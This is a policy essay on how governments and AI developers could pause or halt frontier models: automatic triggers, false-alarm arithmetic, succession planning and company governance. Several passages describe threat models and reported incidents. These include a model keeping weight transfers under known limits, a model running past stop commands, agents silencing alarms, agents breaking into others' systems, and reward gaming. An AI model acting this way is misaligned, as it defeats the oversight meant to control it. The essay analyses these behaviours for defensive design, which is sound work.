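Stock market circuit breakers have several features that an AI halt authority should want. Everyone can see the number that triggers them, so nobody can dispute whether the market has reached it. The pause is short and its length is fixed, so a mistaken halt does little harm. Trading restarts without anyone having to certify that it is safe. A halt also doesn't imply that any company did something wrong, so no company has to fight it to protect its reputation. The suspension of Fable 5 in June had none of these features.

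Stock market circuit breakers are hard to copy for AI because AI risk has no price. A stock index combines the judgements of many people with money at stake, and it updates every second. The warning levels that Tkeshelashvili and colleagues propose are the nearest equivalent for loss of control, but they depend on words such as "sporadic" and "widespread" instead of a measurement. Scores on capability tests are numbers, but they measure what a model can do, and a model can be highly capable without anything having gone wrong.

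In his advice to market regulators, Chen doubts that price alone is a good trigger and would rather look for direct evidence that trading has become disorderly. *Price Dynamics with Circuit Breakers* reports a related result from a mathematical model, in which tying a halt to volatility instead of price weakens the magnet effect. For AI, the direct evidence would be that people can no longer see or control what a model is doing, for example because its activity log has stopped or it is still running after a command to stop. A machine can record such events without any overall measure of risk.

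People and AI models can also exploit a published threshold. A developer that expects a halt might rush to finish a training run or copy a checkpoint to a site the order doesn't cover, much as investors sell before a trading halt to avoid being trapped. It might also stay below the threshold by classing a serious alert as minor. A model trying to send out its own weights could keep each transfer under a known limit. A hostile government or business rival could set off a trigger on purpose, for example by cutting a monitoring link to take a competitor's model out of use.

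These problems are manageable if automatic pauses are short and narrow, because then people gain little by racing to beat a pause or by causing one. Regulators could publish which kinds of event trigger a pause and how long it lasts, but share the exact detection settings only with the developer. This is less clear than publishing a number, but it seems worthwhile for triggers an adversary could dodge, such as a limit on outgoing data. A missed check-in needs less secrecy, since the only way to avoid that trigger is to check in.

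The timed restart needs to change as well. A 15-minute pause may give investors time to calm down, but it doesn't make an AI agent that nobody can monitor any safer. The agent's pause should end once monitoring has worked properly for, say, half an hour. The restart would still be automatic, so no official would have to personally approve it, and the model would be less likely to stop and start repeatedly, as the funds did in August 2015.

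### Which events should pause a model automatically

An automatic pause makes sense when a machine can detect the event reliably, waiting for a person could be harmful, and a mistaken pause does little harm. Other events should lead to a forced decision, in which a named official must, by a fixed deadline, either order a halt or record why not. The list below applies this test and gives illustrative time limits.

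| Event | Automatic pause | Forced decision |
| --- | --- | --- |
| An agent's activity log is silent for 10 minutes | Pause that agent | Only if the log stays silent |
| An agent in a test reaches a forbidden network | Stop that test | Whether to stop related tests |
| A system is still running five minutes after a stop command | Disconnect its machines from the network | Whether to halt other copies |
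| An unapproved transfer leaves the store that holds the weights | Block all transfers from the store | Whether to halt the model |
| A developer misses a scheduled check-in and a second call an hour later | Save a checkpoint and pause training | Whether to withdraw the model from customers |
| A test finds a dangerous new ability | None | Whether to halt training or use |
| A credible outsider reports serious harm | None | Whether to halt the model |

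Suspected theft of weights appears in both columns because halting the model wouldn't stop a human thief from copying the file. Blocking the outgoing connection from where the weights are stored might keep most of the file from getting out, and should do customers little harm if their answers travel by a different route. An official can then find out whether the thief is a person or the model itself. If it is the model, halting it becomes urgent.

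A missed check-in is more ambiguous. The developer's staff might have lost control of their systems, or the phone network might be down. A mistaken pause delays training by a few hours, but withdrawing a model that hospitals use would be a serious mistake if somebody had only slept through a call. A person should therefore decide whether to withdraw a model.

Automatic rules are most valuable when the people in charge are absent, divided or under pressure from the company. They also protect against reasonable people talking themselves out of acting, as OpenAI's staff did in June when they let a test continue after an alert. But they only cover events that somebody foresaw. The 2010 flash crash did not trigger the market-wide breaker, and the people who write an AI rule will miss something too. That is a good reason to keep a general power for officials to order a halt when no listed event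 has occurred, as securities regulators can when they suspend trading for a limited time.

A rule that requires officials to decide by a deadline can fail because nobody decides. If the deadline passes without an answer, a short pause could begin automatically. Otherwise, failing to decide would have the same effect as deciding to carry on. The pause should be narrow enough that officials can't impose a major shutdown by staying silent and so avoid responsibility for it.

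### How many false alarms to expect

Even a very accurate monitor produces many false alarms if it checks often. Suppose a monitor checks 20 models once an hour, and each check has a 1-in-10,000 chance of wrongly finding a problem. A year has 8,760 hours, so the expected number of false pauses is:

20 × 8,760 ÷ 10,000 ≈ 17.5 a year

An automatic trigger that is checked hourly and causes a false pause about once every three weeks would cause more than 1,000 a year if it were checked every minute with the same error rate per check. Each new trigger adds its own errors, so five triggers of this quality, checked hourly, would cause about 88 false pauses a year.

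In theory, requiring two signals to agree greatly reduces false alarms. If each signal has a 1 in 10,000 chance of a false alarm in any hour, and their errors are independent, the chance that both are wrong in the same hour is 1 in 100 million. But the trigger will also miss a real event if either signal misses it. The table is calculated for signals that each catch 90% of real events and miss events independently.

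| Rule for pausing | False pauses a year | Real events caught |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One signal | 17.5 | 90% |
| Either of two signals | 35 | 99% |
| Both signals, independent errors | 0.002, or one in about 570 years | 81% |
| Both signals, one false alarm in ten shared | 1.8 | 81% |

The last row is the realistic concern. If one false alarm in ten has a cause that sets off both signals, false pauses are 1,000 times as common as they would be if the signals were independent. The second signal is still useful, because false pauses are only a tenth as common as with one signal, but one mistake in 570 years is not a safe planning assumption. August 2015 showed how easily one shock can set off hundreds of alarms that look separate.

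Two alarms that read the same log are little better than one. A better pair would be the developer's monitor and a count of network traffic that the cloud company keeps on its own equipment, though a power cut or a faulty software update could still affect both. Independence also reduces the risk of missed events, because an agent that has broken into the developer's systems might be able to silence every alarm the developer runs. At least one signal should therefore come from equipment that neither the developer nor its models can change.

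The right rule depends on what the pause would stop. Pausing one internal agent for an hour disrupts so little that either signal should be enough to trigger it. Across 20 such agents, the 35 false pauses would take up 35 of 175,200 running hours, or 0.02%. Withdrawing a model from millions of customers is far more disruptive, so it is better to require both signals for an automatic withdrawal and let a single signal force a decision on whether to withdraw, accepting that the automatic rule will miss some real events.

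If one signal were enough to trigger a pause, most pauses would be false alarms even with a good monitor. If two real events happened a year, the monitor would catch 1.8 of them on average and raise 17.5 false alarms, so only about one pause in eleven would respond to a real event. Developers can measure the actual false alarm rate before putting a trigger into use by running it on old logs, and then for a few months in a mode that records when it would have fired but stops nothing.

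## Making sure an official is always able to decide

A trigger that forces a decision achieves nothing if nobody is able to decide. The official with the power to halt a model may be under anaesthetic or on a plane, or the post may be vacant. Governments have planned for this problem since the early Cold War, when one attack on a capital could have killed most of the people entitled to give orders. Their continuity-of-government plans set out in advance who takes over, with what powers and from where.

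### What US continuity policy requires

Presidents rewrite this policy every few years. George W. Bush published his version, the White House's *National Continuity Policy* (2007), except for some secret annexes. Barack Obama replaced it in July 2016 with Presidential Policy Directive 40. Joe Biden signed a new policy, National Security Memorandum 32, on 19 January 2025. Two months later, under President Trump, the White House's *Achieving Efficiency Through State and Local Preparedness* (2025) ordered a review of all continuity policies. The order lists Biden's memorandum but not Obama's directive, so the directive had probably lapsed by then. Officials had 180 days to recommend changes, and the memorandum may have changed since.

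The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) sets the working rules. Its *Federal Executive Branch Continuity Program Management Requirements* (2024) replaced the main directive of 2017. The 2024 document is based on Obama's directive, but it is the most recent detailed rulebook and probably still applies.

An agency first identifies its "mission essential functions", the duties that directly carry out its mission and cannot wait even during a disruption. It makes a senior official accountable for each one, works out which people, equipment, records and buildings the duty needs, and looks for single points of failure. A duty that is not on the list gets none of this protection. An agency could easily leave out a halt power that it expects to use once in ten years, so a law creating the power should also declare it essential.

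FEMA then requires a remedy for each kind of loss.

| What the agency loses | What FEMA requires | What a halt authority would need |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The office-holder | An order of succession with at least three posts, listed by title, and where possible one far from the rest | Successors who already have the clearances to see the evidence |
| Contact with the office-holder | A written delegation that states the power, its limits, and when it starts and ends | A delegation that mentions halts specifically |
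| The headquarters staff | Devolution to trained staff in another region, if the agency chooses that option | A second team that can reach every frontier developer |
| The building | An alternate site, with separate power and communications where possible | Copies of the evidence, contact lists and draft orders |

Bush's policy required agencies to be fully operational at an alternate site within 12 hours of activating their plans, and to be able to stay there for up to 30 days. FEMA still uses both figures. Bush's policy also required planners to assume that they would get no warning.

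Twelve hours is too long to wait for a halt. In July, OpenAI's agents spread across Hugging Face's systems in about that time. FEMA's rules allow for something faster. A "hot" site has staff and working equipment around the clock, and devolution can transfer a duty almost immediately because nobody has to travel. The Department of Defense wants its own essential functions restored within 12 hours at most, and as close to immediately as possible. A halt authority could meet that standard cheaply, since it needs little more than a few informed people, secure telephones and a way to send an order.

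The 30-day figure fits better because the suspension of Fable 5 lasted more than 18 days, and somebody had to be able to narrow or lift the order throughout that time.

FEMA also distinguishes between active triggers, where a leader decides to start a continuity plan, and passive triggers, where the plan starts once certain conditions are met because no leader is available to decide. Passive triggers are more valuable for a halt authority, as the case of Lloyd Austin shows.

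### Lloyd Austin's hospital stay

Austin was US defense secretary when he had surgery for prostate cancer on 22 December 2023. He transferred some of his powers to his deputy, Kathleen Hicks, for about 36 hours without telling her why, according to The Washington Times (2025). Nothing went wrong while she held them.

On 1 January 2024 complications sent Austin back to hospital. The ambulance was asked to come without lights or sirens, and staff were told to notify no one, according to The Hill's *Pentagon watchdog finds Austin hospitalization scandal increased security risks*. The next morning he received several drugs that could have affected his thinking. Stewart and Ali, covering the inspector general's findings for Reuters, report that his powers did not pass to Hicks until 2:22 that afternoon. Hicks, who was on holiday in Puerto Rico, did not learn that he was in hospital until 4 January,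 and President Biden did not know for days either.

Austin then took his powers back and kept them during procedures that required moderate sedation on 6 and 8 January, according to the Washington Free Beacon's *Defense Secretary Hid Hospitalization While on Medication That Can Affect Brain Function*. His chief of staff, Kelly Magsamen, had written to another aide, "He can't just go totally dark on his staff."

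After 2:22 p.m. on 2 January, Hicks, a qualified official, legally held the powers, but she did not know that she might be the only person fit to use them. A deputy who thinks her boss is taking a day off will reasonably try to phone him before a hard decision, and she may not cut her holiday short. For some hours before the transfer, the powers also belonged to a man whose judgement the drugs might have impaired, though no crisis tested either weakness.

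ABC News' *Austin failed to tell Congress or the White House* reports that an internal Pentagon review found no ill intent. That seems right, and it makes the case more worrying, because Austin was a private man with an embarrassing illness, and ordinary discretion was enough to hide a gap at the top of the military. The DoD Office of Inspector General's *Review of Responsibilities and Actions Related to the Secretary of Defense’s Hospitalizations* (2025) made 20 recommendations, including improving the flow of information within the department and to the rest of government. One would widen the group of people who must report such a hospital stay, according to CBS News.

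More reporting duties would help, but they still depend on people around the official speaking up. A passive trigger avoids this by transferring power when the official doesn't respond in time, without anyone having to know or explain why. Suppose a duty officer with an urgent AI warning calls the Secretary on two separate networks. If she doesn't answer within 30 minutes, the power to decide on that warning passes to the next person on the list, and the duty officer tells everyone on the list.

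### The afternoon Reagan was shot

On 30 March 1981, a gunman shot President Ronald Reagan outside a Washington hotel, and surgeons operated on him under general anaesthetic. Vice President George H. W. Bush was on a plane in Texas that had no secure voice line.

Senior officials gathered in the White House Situation Room, where Secretary of State Alexander Haig and Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger disagreed about whether Weinberger had raised the alert level of US bomber crews. Haig then went upstairs and told reporters on live television, "I am in control here". He wrongly described the constitutional order as president, vice president and secretary of state. The Congressional Research Service's *Presidential Succession* explains that the Speaker of the House comes after the vice president, followed by the president pro tempore of the Senate.

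Haig later said he had meant only that he was running things at the White House until Bush returned. Even that claim conflicted with the military chain of command, which runs from the president to the defense secretary and does not include the secretary of state. Officials were therefore using at least two lists that afternoon, and the most senior people in the building disagreed about which one applied.

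The Constitution's 25th Amendment lets a president hand over power by signing a letter, or lets the vice president and a majority of the cabinet declare him unable to serve. When Reagan was shot, he had no chance to sign a letter. White House lawyers had the papers for the second route ready, but an aide locked them in a safe, and Vice President George H. W. Bush reached the White House about four and a half hours after the shooting without becoming acting president. The letter has since worked well for planned medical procedures, with George W. Bush signing one twice and Biden once. A mechanism that needs the patient's signature or a cabinet meeting is much weaker in an emergency.

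A halt authority can avoid Haig's mistake with a single short list of the people who can decide, published in advance and kept by both the agency and the developers. The list should cover only the power to halt a model. The people on it may be junior to others in the room, and everyone needs to accept that beforehand.

### Granting the power in advance

A passive trigger gives a subordinate the power to act whenever communications with a superior fail. President Eisenhower gave military commanders this kind of authority over nuclear weapons in 1957. The argument for it was strong, because an enemy who could prevent retaliation by killing the president would have had a reason to try. The commanders could use the weapons only in response to an attack.

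The best-known objection came from McGeorge Bundy, the new national security adviser. In January 1961 he warned President Kennedy that a subordinate commander who faced a large Russian attack and couldn't reach the president could start a nuclear war on his own initiative. Bundy noted that communications could fail at either end. A distant headquarters can't easily tell a broken cable from a destroyed capital, so silence is poor evidence that the capital has been destroyed. The arrangement was also secret for decades, so nobody outside government could ask whether its conditions were strict enough.

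Bundy's objection is weaker against a halt, because a halted model can be restarted. But it still suggests that losing contact with the Secretary should only change who decides, and should never count as a reason to halt anything. The successor must still find that the evidence about the model is good enough to justify a halt.

FEMA's requirements for a written delegation are a good template for the rest. For a halt, one might read roughly as follows:

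- The regional director may halt a model if the Secretary and the deputy secretary have each failed to answer for 30 minutes.
- The halt may last at most 48 hours.
- The regional director may not pass the power to anyone else.
- She must notify everyone on the list as soon as she takes over.
- The power returns to the Secretary when the Secretary answers, but a halt already in force continues until the Secretary lifts it or its 48 hours run out.

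The last condition matters because contact may come and go. Without it, a Secretary who answered the phone for a minute and then lost the line would cancel a halt without hearing the evidence.

### Who would decide under H.R. 9917

Under the kill switch bill before the U.S. House of Representatives, the Secretary of Homeland Security would give the order, acting through the director of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). The bill names no deputy for either official and has no provision for a vacancy in either post.

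CISA's recent history shows why a shutdown authority should always have an official able to decide. Madhu Gottumukkala was CISA's acting director when 2026 began. At the end of February, the Department of Homeland Security moved him to a job at its headquarters, and Nick Andersen, CISA's top cybersecurity official, became acting director, according to Axios' *CISA acting director shifted to new role at DHS* (2026). MeriTalk's *Gottumukkala moves to new DHS role, Andersen named acting CISA director* notes that CISA had not yet had a permanent director in Trump's second term. The Senate did not confirm the president's nominee, Sean Plankey, in 2025, and the White House nominated him again in January 2026, according to SecurityWeek.

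The handover also came during a funding lapse. *CISA leadership* (2026), a blog post that seems to reproduce a Federal News Network report, says that more than two-thirds of CISA's staff were on furlough. CISA would have had to respond to an AI emergency that week with a new acting head and most of its staff away from work.

None of this would have made a halt legally impossible. An acting director can normally do what a permanent one can. But the Federal Vacancies Reform Act generally limits acting service in a Senate-confirmed post to 210 days, with extensions while a nomination is pending. After that, only the head of the department may perform duties that the law reserves for the vacant post. Under H.R. 9917 that would be the Secretary, who could still order a halt. A company resisting the order could argue that the Secretary had not acted "through" a director if no director was lawfully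 serving. Congress could prevent this argument by adding "or whoever is performing the director's duties", and could also let the Secretary act alone if nobody is.

A funding lapse is easier to deal with than a vacancy. During a lapse, US law lets employees keep working without pay on emergencies that threaten human life or property. Each agency decides beforehand which staff that covers, so CISA could put its halt team on the list now. The list would need to include the analysts as well as the person who signs, because an official with nobody to explain the evidence is likely to do nothing or to believe whoever called last.

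Homeland Security is less obviously the right home for the power. Wasil and colleagues recommended in 2024 that the government clarify which agency is responsible for what in an AI emergency, and set up a unit dedicated to forecasting dangerous capabilities and alerting national security advisers. The Commerce Department has the government's AI testing centre and the only experience of suspending a frontier model. CISA knows more about cyberattacks and has a duty to deal with emergencies. Either could do the job, and choosing either would be better than leaving each to assume that the other was handling it.

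### When consultation becomes a veto

H.R. 9917 requires the Secretary to consult the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence but gives neither a formal veto. The duty to consult them can still block an order in practice. If one of them is on a long flight, a cautious lawyer will advise waiting, because a company could later challenge an order issued without the consultation. An official who opposes the halt can also delay it by a day by asking for more analysis.

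A deadline would prevent this. The law could require the Secretary to try to reach both officials but let her go ahead after one hour even if they haven't answered, in which case she would have to consult them afterwards. Their advice is useful because intelligence agencies may know who is behind an attack, but it is rarely useful enough to justify waiting for half the time available.

A newer rule, the memorandum on AI in national security that President Trump signed in June 2026, comes closer to a true veto. According to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), it directs departments to ensure that nobody, "commercial or otherwise", can disable, degrade or modify an AI system that US forces depend on without prior approval. It is probably aimed at companies that withdraw their models from the military over a disagreement, as the Pentagon had feared Anthropic might. But the wording is broad,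 and the models most likely to need a halt are among those the military is most likely to use. A developer that received a halt order from Homeland Security could reply that it was waiting for the Pentagon's approval.

The concern behind the rule is legitimate, because switching off a system in the middle of a military operation could kill people. The Pentagon could address most of this concern by deciding now which systems it cannot do without and keeping a tested alternative for each. For the remaining cases, a named Pentagon duty officer could have one hour to object, and no reply would count as approval. An objection would exempt only the military's own use, and the developer would still have to cut off all other users.

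### When two people claim the office

Two people can also claim the same job. On Friday 24 November 2017 Richard Cordray, director of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, resigned after making his chief of staff, Leandra English, deputy director. The law that created the bureau made the deputy acting director in the director's absence. President Trump instead used the Vacancies Act to appoint his budget director, Mick Mulvaney, as acting director. On Monday morning English and Mulvaney each wrote to the staff as acting director. On Tuesday a judge denied English's emergency request to stop Mulvaney. English dropped her case the following summer, before an appeals court had ruled.

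The judge's first ruling took four days, which is very slow for ordering a halt, even though it is fast for a court. In the Friday-evening example, the weights would have been fully copied a day before a ruling that took that long.

A quieter dispute affected the department that H.R. 9917 puts in charge. When Homeland Security Secretary Kirstjen Nielsen resigned in April 2019, Kevin McAleenan, the head of border protection, became acting secretary. Nielsen had just changed the department's succession papers so that he could. But the Government Accountability Office, which audits the executive branch for Congress, concluded in August 2020 that she had changed the wrong list. Her amendment applied when a secretary was unavailable during a disaster. Under the list for resignations, the job should have gone to the director of CISA. By then the acting secretary was Chad Wolf, whose claim to the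 office depended on McAleenan's. Federal judges blocked or set aside several of Wolf's decisions, finding that he held the post unlawfully or probably did.

An order of succession is easy to confuse with a delegation of powers. A presidential order that CounselStack reproduces defines an order of succession as a list of who takes over an office, and expressly excludes documents that delegate the office's powers. The two documents can therefore name different people, so an agency should check that both name the same person to order a halt.

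Such a defect would have been very damaging in a halt order, because a company could defy the order and be proved right a year later. Congress could address this by making an order valid for its first 48 hours if the person who signed it was on the published list and openly doing the job, even if a court later decides that someone else should have been doing it. After that, someone whose position nobody disputes would have to confirm the order.

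If one claimant orders a halt and the other cancels it, engineers should keep the model off for up to the same 48 hours, or until the president or a court says who holds the office. This rule favours the halt because a halt is usually easier to undo. The rule also lets each claimant stop a company's product for two days, so neither should be able to issue a second order on the same grounds.

### How many officials should have to agree

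Disputes over one office matter less if a quorum rule gives a panel the power to order an AI shutdown or pause. The choice of quorum rule matters more than one might guess.

Suppose that when a halt is needed, each official has an 80% chance of being reachable and ready to act. If three officials must all agree, the chance of getting the order is:

0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 51%

Now suppose that any two of five are enough. The order fails only if nobody is available or exactly one person is, so the chance of success is:

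1 − 0.2⁵ − (5 × 0.8 × 0.2⁴) ≈ 99%

Suppose also that each official has a 2% chance of wrongly favouring a halt when none is needed. The same arithmetic gives the last column.

| Who must agree | Needed halt goes ahead | Unneeded halt goes ahead |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One official, acting alone | 80% | 2% |
| All three of three | 51% | 0.0008% |
| Three of five | 94% | 0.008% |
| Two of five | 99.3% | 0.4% |
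| Any one of five | 99.97% | 9.6% |

Requiring two or three members of a five-member panel to agree leads to fewer wrongful halts and fewer missed ones than relying on a single official. Requiring all three members of a three-member panel almost eliminates wrongful halts but misses nearly half of the needed ones, which is a very poor trade-off for a reversible measure. If two people claim the same seat on the five-member panel, the other four members can ignore both claimants, and any two of those four still succeed 97% of the time.

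Whether two or three of the five panel members should have to agree to a halt depends on how many false alarms reach them. If the panel had to consider all 99 false alarms a year from the earlier example of 100 early calls, it would wrongly halt a model about once every two and a half years if two members had to agree, and about once every 130 years if three did. In practice, analysts would dismiss most of those calls before they reached the panel, so requiring two members seems tolerable for a short halt. Requiring three would be reasonable for a long halt, when there is more time to find people.

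These figures again assume that the officials fail independently. Suppose instead that a network failure cuts off every official in one crisis in ten, and that each is available 89% of the time when the network works, which keeps each official's overall availability at 80%. Suppose also that half of each official's 2% error rate comes from a single misleading report that convinces the whole panel.

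| Who must agree | Needed halt goes ahead | Unneeded halt goes ahead |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One official, acting alone | 80% | 2% |
| All three of three | 63% | 1.0% |
| Three of five | 89% | 1.0% |
| Two of five | 90% | 1.1% |
| Any one of five | 90% | 5.9% |

Under the two-of-five rule, the chance that a needed halt fails rises from 0.7% to 10%. Adding people doesn't help, because a panel of 50 would still fail in the one crisis in ten when nobody can be reached. The rule that all three must agree works slightly better than before for needed halts, since its members now tend to be available at the same time. But it loses almost all of its advantage in preventing wrongful halts, because three people who have read the same bad report are likely to make the same mistake.

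Spreading the panel across sites would reduce the risk from the network failure. If two of the five members work from another site with communications that the failure doesn't affect, the success rate for two of five rises back from 90% to 98%, and with three members there it is 99.6%. FEMA already asks agencies to plan four ways of reaching people, from ordinary telephones and the internet down to satellite phones and mobile radio. It also warns against relying on telework alone, since a power cut or cyberattack could disable it. Choosing members from different departments would also help, because a funding lapse or leadership dispute in one may not affect the others.

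A panel spread over five cities can still be misled if all its members rely on the same faulty test result. At least one member should therefore get advice from analysts who use separate data, such as the cloud company's records instead of the developer's. That member's disagreement will sometimes delay a justified halt, but it can't prevent one if any two of the five members can order it.

The 80% is an assumption that an agency can replace with a measurement. If the agency calls each panel member once a month at an unannounced hour, it will have 60 results after a year, including some from weekends and holidays. Calling all five at once would also show how often they are unreachable at the same time, which matters more than the average.

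## Halting a model when the company's own leadership is in dispute

A developer can usually stop its own model faster than any government panel can, because its engineers control the machines and need no legal finding first. It can also choose not to, as Anthropic did in June when it kept Fable 5 running until the government's order arrived. Either way, a few people at the top of the company decide. If they are fighting each other, as OpenAI's leaders were in November 2023, the engineers may not know whose order to follow.

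### Five days at OpenAI

A six-member nonprofit board controlled OpenAI at the time. On Thursday 16 November, it voted to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman, and appoint the chief technology officer, Mira Murati, as interim chief executive, according to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*. Murati learned of the decision that evening, according to Synthedia's *Timeline of the 106-Hour OpenAI Saga, Altman Will Return, New Board Formed*. The same night, Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist and a board member, texted Altman to ask for a meeting.

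At noon Pacific time on Friday, Altman joined a video call with every director except Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president (Tech Brew, 2023). They told him he was fired. The board then briefed Microsoft, which owned 49% of OpenAI's for-profit subsidiary, but the rest of the management team learned of the firing from the public announcement, according to *The CEO Is O̶u̶t̶ In*. By the end of the day, Brockman had resigned, along with three senior researchers and dozens of other staff.

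On Saturday investors pressed the board to reverse its decision and many executives threatened to quit, as The Week's *OpenAI's Ctrl+Z on Sam Altman* (2023) recounts. At one meeting, Murati and other executives told the directors to explain themselves or resign within 30 minutes, or the executive team would leave. On Sunday Murati invited Altman to headquarters to discuss his return. The talks failed, and the board replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, the former head of the streaming company Twitch.

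On Monday Sutskever wrote that he "deeply regrets" his part in the dismissal. By then Microsoft had offered jobs to Altman, Brockman and the rest of the staff. By the end of the day, almost all of OpenAI's 770 employees had signed an open letter telling the directors that they "did not have the competence to oversee OpenAI", according to Raconteur. On Wednesday 22 November OpenAI announced an "agreement in principle" for Altman to return, but it did not declare him officially reinstated, with a new three-member board, until 29 November (Metz, 2023, *Sam Altman is officially reinstated as OpenAI's CEO*).

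### Who could have stopped a model that week

Nobody is known to have wanted to halt a model during OpenAI's leadership dispute. In a memo, the company attributed the dispute to "a breakdown in communication between Sam and the board", not to its safety practices. The last column of the table is therefore a judgement about what would have happened if a dangerous model had turned up that week.

| Day | Chief executive | Who could have ordered a halt | Would staff have obeyed? |
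| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Friday 17 | Altman until noon, then Murati | Murati or the board | Probably, if Murati gave the order |
| Saturday 18 | Murati | Murati or the board | Murati, probably; the board, less likely |
| Sunday 19 | Murati, then Shear | Whoever held the office at that hour, or the board | Many would have asked Murati first |
| Monday 20 and Tuesday 21 | Shear | Shear or the board | Doubtful |
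| Wednesday 22 | Shear on paper, with Altman due back | Shear or the board on paper, Altman in practice | Altman, yes |

OpenAI's board had the legal power all week to order a halt, but by Monday nearly everyone who could have carried one out wanted the board to resign. If Shear had told an engineer to stop a training run, the engineer could easily have taken it for a move against Altman, or an attempt to damage the company before its staff left for Microsoft. Microsoft ran the data centres OpenAI used and could have cut off the machines itself, but it was not neutral, because it had offered to hire Altman and OpenAI's staff.

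A real emergency might have changed this. An engineer who could see a model copying out its own weights would probably have stopped it without asking who was chief executive. Ambiguous evidence is a harder case because staff have to trust someone else's word that the danger is real, and that week they no longer trusted what the board told them.

OpenAI's problem was different from the one at the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, where two people claimed the same job. OpenAI staff knew who the chief executive was but didn't accept the people who had chosen him, so a published order of succession would not have helped much.

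### What OpenAI has changed since 2023

OpenAI's board now has a Safety and Security Committee, which since September 2024 has had the power to delay a release until the company deals with its safety concerns. In October 2025 the attorneys general of California and Delaware agreed not to oppose OpenAI's conversion of its business into a public benefit corporation, a company that must weigh a stated public purpose alongside profit. In return they obtained commitments about this committee:

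- It belongs to the nonprofit, which can appoint and remove the company's directors.
- It can require safety measures up to and including halting a release, even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it.
- Its chair sits on the nonprofit's board and can observe the company's board, but is not a member of it.
- On safety and security questions, the company's directors must consider only OpenAI's mission and not shareholders' financial interests.

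The committee's chair now has some distance from the company's board, which is a clear improvement on 2023, when the directors who could have ordered a halt were the same people fighting over the chief executive. The distance is modest because the two boards began with mostly the same members. Directors also have reason to be wary of a confrontation, since all but one of those who voted to remove Altman have left.

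The committee has explicit power to halt releases, but that power would not have applied to the model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face, because OpenAI never meant to release it. The committee can also oversee how OpenAI develops models, and the board could presumably stop a training run, but part-time directors are unlikely to do that overnight.

Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, as revised in April 2025, the chief executive or a designated deputy makes the final decision on a model, with advice from an internal safety group, and the board can reverse it. The deputy can act when the chief executive is unreachable, such as on a flight, but it is unclear whether the deputy keeps that power if the board dismisses the chief executive.

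### Who decides at Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, make "the ultimate determination" on the company's risk assessments and on the training and release plans that follow from them. They must then tell the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that chooses some of Anthropic's directors, what they decided. A decision to go ahead needs the approval of the board and the trust only if it rests heavily on the argument that competitors would create much the same risk anyway.

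Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* names no stand-in for either of its two decision-makers and no way to break a tie between them. It seems to require both to approve a new model, so either could block one, but it is much less clear whether either could stop a run already under way if the other objected. The policy's timetable is also too slow for a crisis lasting days, since risk reports come every three to six months and outside reviewers have 30 days to comment. The 2025 version committed Anthropic to "internal safety procedures for incident scenarios", but the current list of governance commitments has no such item. Anthropic may well still have these procedures, but outsiders can't tell who would act under them.

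Google DeepMind relies more on committees. Under the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, plans for dealing with a dangerous capability go to bodies such as its AGI Safety Council. A council can keep working after losing a member, but somebody has to convene it. Unlike OpenAI in 2023, Google DeepMind also has a parent company whose executives could settle a dispute inside the laboratory. Meta's framework of the same month committed it to stop developing a model whose risk reached a "critical" level, but somebody still has to declare that the model has reached it.

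### Dropping the promise to pause, and pausing anyway

Anthropic's policy used to contain something close to a standing order to pause development and deployment if a model was about to reach a new level of danger and the matching safeguards weren't ready. Version 3.0 of the policy removed it in February 2026.

Anthropic argued that pausing alone would let less careful developers take the lead. It also said the old rule gave it a reason not to admit that a model had reached a threshold, because doing so could force a pause. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary from the research organisation GovAI, mostly accept these arguments. They had doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and they note that the old policy had an escape clause for when competitors lacked similar safeguards. They would rather a company be honest about its limits than leave in place a commitment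 it won't follow.

The case against the change is also strong. A public promise made it embarrassing to release a model without adequate safeguards, and an actual pause would have credibly signaled that the danger was serious. Eleven other companies had adopted frameworks like Anthropic's, and some may now weaken theirs.

When a company's leaders are in dispute, a written rule gives a mid-level employee something to enforce, whereas a discretionary policy depends on the judgement of whoever is in office that day. Anthropic (2026) clarified in April that it remains free to pause whenever it sees fit, but somebody still has to decide to. Its argument about competitors also applies mainly to long pauses. Anthropic could promise on its own to stop a run for a few days after certain alarms, and this would barely affect its competitive position.

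OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some work last summer after their agents had broken into other organisations' systems. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, a stage of training by trial and error, on the latest models it meant to deploy. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold in mid-August. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a pause of several weeks covering only the higher-risk training environments for unreleased models. In February, Anthropic had also thrown away three days of training on Mythos Preview and returned to an earlier checkpoint after the model showed signs of gaming its rewards.

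These cases are good evidence that developers can interrupt training and resume it without disaster. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Nolan that the industry needs "predictable, verifiable pacing" and "not just ad hoc decisions to slow down" (*Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, 2026). His criticism matters even more in a leadership crisis, because leaders who are in dispute may not be able to agree on an ad hoc decision.

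In November Anthropic went further and delayed the start of its next model's initial training by at least six weeks, to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes an essay in which Amodei says that no incident prompted the delay and that the company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. He calls six weeks "very substantial" given that leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

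Anthropic's six-week delay is the best evidence for its view that it doesn't need a binding promise to be careful. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, calls the essay a step in the right direction but thinks that making the risks very small would take many years of slowdown and probably an international agreement. Lifland's organisation, the AI Futures Project, would rather pause AI research and development as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate an agreement with China. If that much time is needed, a six-week delay is more useful as practice than as protection. It was also fairly easy practice, because Anthropic had not started the run and its chief executive was firmly in charge.

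### A duty officer who doesn't need approval

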